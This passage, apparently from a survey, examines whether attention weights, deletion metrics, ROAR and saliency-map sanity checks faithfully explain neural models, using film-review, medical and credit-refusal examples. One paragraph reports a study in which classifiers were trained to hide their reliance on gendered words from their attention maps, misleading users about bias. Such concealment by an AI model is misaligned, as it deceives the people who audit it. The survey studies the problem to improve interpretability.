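where λ sets how much the adversary gains by attending differently. Because one set of parameters had to work for every input, it had much less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search. It still succeeded to a considerable extent. On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries with an average divergence of at least 0.4 from the original attention and an F1 within 0.01 of the original model's. They concluded that attention is easy to manipulate, but that searching input by input had greatly exaggerated how easy.

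The fourth experiment was a diagnostic for whether attention weights contain useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler model that processes each word without its context, and gave it fixed weights from different sources. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
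| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original attention weights than with weights it learned itself, although the advantage was tiny on review sentences. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both kinds of review. On anaemia they did as well as the original weights, but Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that they were also closer to the original there. These adversaries were more extreme than the ones with an F1 close to the original's. On diabetes the adversary's own F1 had fallen to 0.690, so the diabetes comparison is slightly biased against it.

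This is good evidence that attention isn't arbitrary, but weak evidence of faithfulness. The simple model does better when the weights pick out words informative about the task. If doctors marked the important words in each discharge summary, their marks might help it just as much, but we would learn nothing from them about how the original model worked.

The trained adversary has a different limitation, which is that it is a second model and may work differently from the first, like the two programs that produce the same factorials, one by multiplying and the other by looking them up. Attention could then be a faithful explanation of both models. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, Jain and Wallace's test relies on the prediction assumption and the trained adversary on the model assumption, and neither assumption holds in general.

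Jain and Wallace established that in many recurrent classifiers the output hardly depends on which words get the attention, so a heat map doesn't show which words the model needed. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that this doesn't make the heat map false, and that a fair test has to compare any alternative heat map with chance variation and with a model that can produce it. They did not show that attention is faithful, and they said the adversaries they found should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. In a 2020 AIhub summary of the work, *explaining machine learning models for natural language*, they cautioned against a one-size-fits-all view.

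### What later work concluded

*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) also criticised the trained adversary. It argued that making the adversary copy every output, including the original model's mistakes, severely restricts the search, because a model that repeats those mistakes probably relies on similar patterns in the data. It also pointed out that we can't tell whether very different attention weights are a trick or a second good explanation unless we know which explanations of the input are plausible.

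In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention without assuming exclusivity. They deliberately set a low standard, ignoring the earlier layers and examining only whether the weights show how much each input to the attention layer matters. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. In one group of models, the final attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither erasing the sentence with the highest weight nor erasing a random one changed the decision. When only one of the two erasures changed the decision, it was usually the erasure of the sentence with the highest weight.

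Serrano and Smith then erased items in order of attention until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance correctly, no other order should regularly change the decision with fewer erasures. Attention did better than a random order but often worse than an order based on gradients. In ten of the 16 models that read words in context, the gradient order needed fewer erasures for more than half of the inputs. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Their condition is easier to accept than exclusivity because it allows for several good explanations and counts against attention only if its ranking is inefficient. But they still changed the weights of a finished model, so part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to them too.

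*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the papers that followed. Perhaps the most worrying result it describes comes from Pruthi and colleagues, who trained classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised them for attending to words such as pronouns. The models still relied on those words, but their attention maps no longer showed this, and users wrongly believed the models were unbiased. Attention maps can therefore hide a real reason for a prediction, though these models were trained specifically to produce this effect.

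Whether attention weights explain a model's output seems to depend on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that in tasks with a single text, such as judging the sentiment of a review, attention works more like a gate and its weights don't explain the output. In tasks with a second text, such as translation, they found that changing the learned weights significantly damages performance. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) fits this pattern. It reports an attempt to train Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary for question answering and inference, which failed to produce different attention. This is a reason not to generalise from film reviews, though a failed search doesn't prove that no such adversary exists.

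Later work also cast doubt on the condition both sides had accepted, that attention should agree with other measures of importance. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues compared several established explanation methods, found only slight agreement among them, and concluded that agreement shouldn't be a criterion. *ICE* (2026) scored attention and gradients in seven language models by a win rate, and classed anything below 50% as "anti-faithful". When it tested English explanations by deletion, 18 of 56 combinations were anti-faithful. Most of those used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to uninformative words at the start of a sentence. If gradients can be this unfaithful, their disagreement with attention is only weak evidence that attention is unfaithful.

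Large language models have many layers of attention, so the early results may not carry over to them. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention that several small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens (words or parts of words). This had no effect on the behaviour of GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model, possibly harmed a larger LLaMA model, and in a fourth model had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out. They conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. But the change was small in absolute terms. In the smaller LLaMA model, for example, the share of attention rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139. They also ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds, and didn't check that attention had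 increased at the longer distances where they report no effect. The experiment is better evidence against adjusting attention in this way than against attention as an explanation.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate, which it said had neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. Bibal and colleagues thought the disagreement was hard to resolve partly because each paper used its own tasks and models and there was no agreed way to evaluate faithfulness.

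### Whether it is worth refuting methods by counterexample

Jacovi and Goldberg think this approach is unproductive, because researchers who look for a counterexample will almost always find one. Every method then fails, so a bank still doesn't know which one to use.

A counterexample is still useful when people believe that a method always works, and before 2019 many people read attention maps as if they always worked. Once people stop believing this, further counterexamples add less. But researchers can test necessary conditions without trying to refute a method outright.

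Researchers can choose a weaker necessary condition. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) studied models that produce an answer and a written explanation together. They tested only whether the answer and the explanation were associated inside the model, which they consider necessary for faithfulness. When their models did well, they claimed only that the models had the potential to produce faithful explanations. This condition is harder to object to than exclusivity, but passing it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, as with the easier test in the table of probabilities.

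Another option is to report a score in place of a verdict. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two conditions in this way. *Consistency* is the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same output. *Sufficiency* is the probability that another input gets the same output if the explanation is true of it, even if the method explained that input differently. In symbols, for a model *f*, an explanation method *e* and an input *x*:

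consistency(*x*) = P( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) )

sufficiency(*x*) = P( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*) is true of *x*′ )

Suppose a method gives 200 applicants the explanation "applied after midnight", and the bank's model refused 190 of them. For any of those 190, the consistency is 190/200, or 0.95. Another 50 people also applied after midnight but got different explanations, and the model refused 10 of them. In total, the model refused 200 of the 250 people who applied after midnight, so the sufficiency is 0.80. Averaging over all applicants gives a score for the method as a whole, so one odd case no longer decides the result.

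The scores depend on who applies. If the second group were five times as large and the model refused the same proportion of them, sufficiency would fall to 240/450, or 0.53, although neither the model nor the explanation had changed. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore say that faithfulness may need to be reassessed in each new setting. In their example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

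A high consistency score can still mean very little. An explanation that only said "the application was refused" would have perfect consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP, a popular attribution method, also has perfect consistency, because its scores always add up to the model's output minus a constant. Anyone can therefore recover the output from the explanation, but the score for any particular word may still be wrong.

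Researchers can also limit a test to one model and one task, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. Results in *ICE* suggest this is necessary. In one set, attention had a win rate of 44% for GPT-2 on film reviews and 71% for the same model on news, while a Qwen model reached 95% on the film reviews. A bank that wanted to use attention maps would learn little from an average of these figures. It would have to run the test on its own model and applicants, and repeat it whenever either changed.

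## Deleting the words an explanation names

Researchers who want to measure faithfulness itself, and not just test a necessary condition of it, most often delete part of the input. If a model labelled a review negative because of the word "dull", its confidence in that label should fall when "dull" is deleted. The method needs no human judges or knowledge of the model's internals, and it gives every explanation a score. But there are several ways to delete words, and they often give conflicting scores.

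### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard scores. Suppose *s*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to its original output for the input *x*, and *R* is the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when we delete the rationale, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when we delete everything else, so a low score is good. (This is not the sufficiency that Dasgupta and colleagues defined, which is better when higher.)

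A rationale that contained the whole review would have a perfect sufficiency of 0, so it only makes sense to compare rationales of similar length. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the results. They tried this on attention, on gradients and on LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs for many altered versions of the input. They also gave words random scores for comparison. These are their results for film reviews, for checking claims against a text, and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

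| | Reviews: compr. | Reviews: suff. | Claims: compr. | Claims: suff. | Inference: compr. | Inference: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best in every column. Attention did no better than random on sufficiency for claims, and worse than random for inference. On film reviews, though, attention agreed best with the words people had marked, which fits the idea that its explanations can be plausible without being faithful.

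LIME's success may be less impressive than it looks, because LIME works by altering inputs and watching the output. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that metrics based on altered inputs favour explanation methods based on similar alterations. They show that, for a wide class of these metrics, some attribution gets the best score by definition. That attribution may be LIME's, SHAP's or the plain gradient, depending on how the metric alters the inputs. Their argument doesn't cover comprehensiveness exactly, but the same worry applies.

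### How the two scores can conflict

On the film reviews, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness but lost to it on sufficiency. A small invented example shows how this can happen. A model reads "Extremely dull and tedious" and gives a probability of 0.9 that the review is negative. "Dull" and "tedious" are interchangeable for this model, and "extremely" matters only beside one of them. Ignoring "and", the probabilities are:

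| Words left in the review | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| "extremely" | 0.5 |
| "dull", "tedious" or both | 0.6 |
| "extremely" with "dull", "tedious" or both | 0.9 |

Now compare two rationales of one word each:

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| "extremely" | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

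"Dull" is the better rationale by sufficiency, but "extremely" is better by comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. "Dull" supports the output better when it is alone, but deleting it matters little as long as "tedious" remains. "Extremely" has no effect alone, but no other word can replace it. The linearity assumption fails because each word's effect depends on the others.

A third metric, infidelity, treats an attribution as a set of predictions. If the attribution gives "extremely" a score of 0.3, deleting that word should lower the probability by 0.3. When several words go at once, the attribution predicts the sum of their scores. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

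infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

In the example, deleting only "dull" or only "tedious" changes nothing, and deleting only "extremely" lowers the probability by 0.3. Attributions of 0, 0 and 0.3 for "dull", "tedious" and "extremely" therefore have a perfect infidelity of 0, although they imply that "dull" and "tedious" together don't matter. Attributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 have an infidelity of 0.01. If we delete the words in pairs instead, the second set does better, with an infidelity of 0.013 compared with 0.053 for the first. This is because deleting "dull" and "tedious" together lowers the probability by 0.4, while their attributions in the first set add up to 0.

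Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these three metrics can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features and three attributions, each of which beats the other two on a different metric. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't require an unusual model.

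### Inputs unlike the training data

The most common objection to deletion is that it creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. A network trained on full reviews was not trained on one-word reviews like "dull", so its output for that review may be poor evidence of how it handled the original. The bank that refuses every incomplete form is an extreme case, because deleting any field leads to a refusal, whether or not that field affected the original decision.

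Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect could be. A standard image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new classifiers trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to label the photographs was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

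This shows that a large fall in accuracy after deletion is poor evidence that the deleted pixels were important. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference, though, because the original classifier may have relied on details that were gone, while the new ones learned to rely on what was left.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a metric called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

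1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training and the test data.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% with the average colour, then do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train five new models from scratch on each altered set of training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

They first checked this on invented data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones started to be removed.

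They then tested 18 versions of explanation methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Without retraining, gradients and two related methods seemed to work. With retraining, all three did worse than a random ranking at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad, a popular refinement that averages the attributions from many noisy copies of an image, didn't help. However, two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random on all three collections.

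Even the success of those two variants is open to doubt. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that altering heat maps without consulting the model or the data can often improve their ROAR scores. Such changes can't add information about the model, so a better score doesn't show that a heat map contains more of it. They traced the problem to a bias in favour of blurry heat maps. This bias probably arises because deleting scattered pixels leaves neighbours from which a new model can work out what is missing, whereas following a blurry heat map deletes a whole region. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely spread pixels.

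A more basic objection to ROAR is that the retrained model isn't the one whose output we wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the original model may not have used those inputs, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the input. They expect to detect such redundancy from a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy is deleted.

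This defence seems too optimistic. Suppose two banks train networks on the same records, and one network relies on the hour of application while the other relies on debts. An explanation method that always names the hour is right about the first network and wrong about the second. But ROAR gives it the same score for both, because it deletes the hour from the same records and trains new networks, so the original network doesn't affect the result. *GANMEX* (2020) makes a similar objection, describing ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset. ROAR's score is useful for that purpose, but it doesn't measure faithfulness to a particular model.

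Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to use only real ones. Rawal and colleagues propose a test that finds the real applicants most similar to this one on the features an explanation names as most important, then checks whether the model's outputs for those applicants predict its output for this one. On models built to hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP, their test passed every check, while two metrics that alter inputs failed half of theirs. The drawback is that a feature can predict the model's outputs without affecting them. If people who apply at night also tend to be in debt, an explanation that names debts could do well on this test even though the model uses only the time of application.

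### Early attempts to test the metrics

Researchers also began to evaluate the metrics themselves. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) borrowed its approach from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. It tested whether a metric ranked explanation methods in the same order from one image to the next, and whether different metrics gave similar results for the same method. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it found that metrics for heat maps don't all measure the same notion of fidelity.

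The first of these checks is reasonable for someone who wants a single best method, but a good metric may not need to pass it. One method might be more faithful on photographs of birds and another on photographs of cars, and a good metric would then have to change its ranking. Passing the check also doesn't show that a metric is valid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reused two of the checks, notes that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

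*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) also found that metrics could conflict, and proposed to compare them by their *diagnosticity*. This is the probability that, given two explanations, a metric gives the better score to the one that is in fact more faithful. Nobody usually knows which one that is, so the comparison was between explanations from established methods and random ones, on the assumption that the random ones were less faithful. If Hooker and colleagues were right that some established methods do worse than random, this assumption won't always hold. (*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extended the idea to written explanations, using models edited for the purpose.)

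The deletion metrics, which researchers use to decide which explanation to believe, did badly on this measure. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a version of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for a version of sufficiency, when choosing at random would give 0.5. Softer versions, which use each word's importance score instead of simply deleting or keeping the word, reached 0.529 and 0.462. Ties may explain some of the low scores, since a metric that gives both explanations the same score hasn't identified the better one.

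### Comparing a rationale with random words

Deleting almost any words from a text can lower the model's confidence, so a comprehensiveness of 0.4 means little unless we know how much deleting other words would have lowered it. DeYoung and colleagues reported random results for reference but left the comparison to the reader. *ICE* builds the comparison into the metric.

The test takes the 20% of words with the highest scores as the rationale and measures how much of the model's original signal survives when only those words remain:

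retention = (*s*(*R* alone) − *s*(empty)) / (*s*(*x*) − *s*(empty))

Here *s*(empty) is the model's probability for an empty input, so a retention of 0 means the rationale did no better than no text, and 1 means it did as well as the full input. The test repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that the rationale scores higher than.

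In one of its examples, the model gives the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 with no text. The retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If this is higher than the retention for 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

*ICE* repeats all its tests with retrieval infill, which replaces the words with words from other texts instead of deleting them. The input keeps its normal length but can still be nonsense. In the same example, retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

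The main experiment applied both versions to models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. *ICE* labels 18 of the combinations tested by deletion "anti-faithful", which is a little strong. Sixteen of them had win rates between 40% and 50%, so most of these explanations were slightly worse than random words. They are still unreliable, and the raw scores would not have shown this.

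The results also depended on how words were removed. For a small Llama model on the inference task, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. On long film reviews, the same model's attention had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill. *ICE* counts a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and switching methods moved attention across that line in five of 28 comparisons. The wording of the instruction also affected the results. On single sentences from film reviews, attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 72.7% with a standard instruction and 43.4% with a minimal one. In that case the change may be real, because a model may process the same review differently when the instruction changes.

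*ICE* also compared its verdicts with those from raw deletion scores for larger models, using steps of written reasoning instead of single words. The two verdicts conflicted in 53 of 120 cases, and the raw score was more favourable in 49 of those. In one case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on a set of common-sense questions, but a win rate of only 19%. Deleting the steps the explanation named did great damage, but usually less than deleting random steps.

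Comparing with random words partly solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since the random rationales are just as short and unnatural. But beating them is a low standard, because someone with a list of emotional words could pick out "gorgeous" and "seductive" without running the model and would probably beat most random choices. A high win rate therefore doesn't distinguish a faithful explanation from a sensible guess about the task, which makes the test closer to a sanity check than to a measurement of faithfulness.

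For three of the models on the inference task, *ICE* measured how much the words chosen by attribution overlapped with the words people had marked. This overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in either direction), though with about 400 examples per model, the test could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14. The result is good evidence that agreement with people can't replace a deletion test. It is weaker evidence that the win rate measures faithfulness, because a score that measured neither faithfulness nor plausibility would also be uncorrelated with human judgement.

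### What an explanation claims

If two metrics conflict, it is natural to ask which one is right. Shanklin and colleagues think this is often the wrong question. They describe a metric as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They translate eight existing metrics into this form, including these four:

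| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall in probability | Average |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A small fall in probability | Average |
| Infidelity | A chosen range of changes to the input | A small squared error in the predicted fall | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random groups of features replaced | Larger falls for groups with higher total scores | Correlation |

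ROAR doesn't fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

In Shanklin and colleagues' view, all these metrics test whether an explanation's claim about the model is true, but they rely on different interpretations of that claim. Someone who highlights "dull" might mean that the model needed the word or that the word was enough to support the output. In the invented review, both claims are false of "dull", but the second is closer to the truth. We can't tell which claim to test from the highlight alone, or from a general requirement that explanations be accurate. Shanklin and colleagues therefore call faithfulness "incompletely specified". We can choose an appropriate metric only once we know how people will interpret the explanation and what they will use it for.

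Jacovi and Goldberg's aligned faithfulness is based on a similar idea. Shanklin and colleagues add a way to identify the choices built into a metric, so that a bank or an auditor can ask for a reason for each one.

This account convincingly explains why comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict, but it works less well for the 44-point gap between deletion and infill in *ICE*. Few people who look at a heat map mean to make a claim about deleted words rather than replaced ones, so at least part of that gap is probably measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this, saying that the choice of what replaces a removed feature may be a matter of meaning in some settings and of measurement in others. Conflicts between metrics are therefore not always harmless differences in what they test.

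### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Their main example is close to the loan case. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice stating the "principal reasons". This duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. The regulation's official interpretation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the bank that refused the applicant at 01:40 were in the US, it would have to name the hour, however odd that looked.

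Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed a way to choose which reasons to give applicants whom a model refuses, and the company later applied for a patent on it. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile, an invented or typical applicant whom the model would approve. It replaces the profile's entries with the applicant's, one factor at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each factor raises the model's risk estimate. The refusal notice lists the factors with the largest averages.

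Shanklin and colleagues examine two of the choices in this method. The first is the reference profile, which can change the reasons. Suppose a model adds 1 point of risk for each year missing from an applicant's credit history and 2 points for every 10% of her credit limit that she uses. She has a 4-year history and uses 60% of her limit.

| Reference profile | Points from history | Points from credit use | Main reason |
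|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved: 5 years, 30% used | 1 | 6 | Credit use |
| Very strong: 15 years, 20% used | 11 | 8 | Short history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting supports a profile close to the standard for approval. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her, and it is also meant to teach her where she fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares applicants with those who only just passed. The Wells Fargo method allows such a profile, although its published illustration uses a much stronger one. The law doesn't quite settle which profile to use, since the other example uses the average of all applicants and no particular method is required. But a bank that chose a very strong profile would need a good reason.

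The second choice is how to treat factors that act together, and here the law gives much less guidance. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 points of risk, but only when an applicant has both. Past late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect equally:

| Factor | Points the method assigns | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
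|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries, but the applicant would gain more by fixing her credit use alone than by fixing either of those. If the figure for her credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column would fix this case but fail for the applicant who had both missed a payment and applied after midnight. Either factor alone was enough for a refusal, so both would get a score of zero and be left out of the notice.

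Regulation B requires a lender to give the actual principal reasons but not to explain how each factor affected the result, and it doesn't say how to rank factors that work together. Splitting joint effects makes sense if the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the refusal, and less sense if it is meant to help the applicant find errors or improve her chances. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer an alternative rule, so a bank that uses the method would have to justify that choice itself.

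## Randomising the model's weights

Researchers can also test an explanation by keeping the input and changing the model, the reverse of a deletion test. A neural network's weights hold what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers destroys that learning, and any explanation of it must change too. If an engineer randomises the weights of the bank's network and the explanation software still reports "hour of application 0.80, debts 0.05", the software can't have based those scores on anything the network had learned about repayments.

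*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this condition to saliency maps, which are heat maps for image classifiers. Two popular methods produced almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Critics have since shown that such results depend a lot on how researchers run the test.

### How gradient heat maps work

An image classifier gives each possible label a score. The gradient of that score has one number for each pixel, which is how fast the score would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. Software computes these numbers by working backwards from the output to the pixels. Raw gradients look speckled when drawn as a heat map, so researchers have invented variants. These are the main ones that Adebayo and colleagues tested, with their verdicts:

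| Method | What it computes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The gradient itself | Passed |
| GradCAM | A coarse map from the last convolutional layer, with gradients as weights | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Each pixel's gradient times the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient on a path from a blank image to the real one, times the difference between the two | Mixed |
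| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Failed |

### Three ways to destroy what a network learned

The main experiments used Inception v3, a large network that classifies the photographs in ImageNet, and small networks for handwritten digits (a dataset called MNIST) and for pictures of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues destroyed what these networks had learned in three ways:

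1. *Cascading randomisation.* They replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and drew the heat maps again. They then did the same to the next layer down, and continued until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps.
2. *Independent randomisation.* They randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were, to see which layers a heat map depended on.
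3. *Shuffled labels.* They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trained new networks until these got more than 95% of the training images "right". A network can only do this by memorising, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing.

In each case they compared the new heat maps with the original network's heat maps for the same images, using four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations between the pixels' scores, one with the scores' signs and one without. The third was SSIM, which compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of the edges in them. To calibrate the measures, they compared real heat maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on every measure.

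Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed on any network, even when every weight was random. A separate example used Inception v4, a large network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation heat map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights, so a doctor could not have learned from it which bones the trained network relied on.

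The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation. The correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included.

Shuffling the labels substantially changed the gradient and GradCAM heat maps. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, although they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. So even in these experiments, guided backpropagation was somewhat sensitive to training.

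Adebayo and colleagues gave no numerical cut-off for passing, and their measures don't always support their verdicts. On Inception v3, for example, GradCAM's SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed.

### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It has no access to the classifier, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some of the heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, most of the edges are on the bird. People expect a bird classifier to use the bird, so they find a heat map that highlights those edges convincing. They would find it just as convincing if the classifier had learned nothing, or if it recognised the species by the colour of the sky.

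Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show how a heat map can come to mark edges. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image. At each position it multiplies nine pixels by nine weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is the sum of all the totals. Each pixel away from the border lies under nine positions of the filter, and its gradient is

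gradient = sum of the filter weights that fall on the pixel at positions where the total is positive

In a plain patch of sky, all nine totals have the same sign, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge, some totals are positive and others negative, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels and the edge shows up in the heat map. The edge shows up even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar occurs in networks with many layers.

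Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have a related problem. In a picture of a white digit on black, every black pixel has the value zero, so its score is also zero. The digit therefore remains recognisable whatever the gradients are.

### Signs, black pixels and the choice of measure

In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had reported that explanations of networks with random weights were similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, defended the method in a note, arguing that the similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

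One was to include the black background. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and integrated gradients gives all those pixels a score of zero for any network when it starts from a black image. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation. In a simulation with two unrelated sets of positive scores, the correlation was above 0.8 when half the scores were zero in both. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and the randomised network fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. They calculated that it could hardly fall further, because the gradients in both maps are still multiplied by the same pixel values. Two maps with random gradients had an average correlation of 0.424.

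The other choice was to ignore the signs. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

This is a convincing defence of the scores from integrated gradients, and the later paper reports the correlation both with and without signs. It is a weaker defence of the heat maps, because people who see one without signs still see a digit that barely depends on the network. Sundararajan and Taly accept that attributions need more careful visualisation, and they don't claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy. Their reply doesn't cover guided backpropagation.

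The choice of measure still matters in recent work. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised the weights of a medical image classifier that produces its own heat maps. The top 10% of patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity between the maps was 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure, but it was high because both maps were smooth and had no negative values.

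### Tasks where both maps could be right

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a different objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The heat maps for a trained network and a random one may be similar because both are correct. The digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so both networks respond to it, and a correct map for either will highlight it. ImageNet photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree, since many show one object in the centre.

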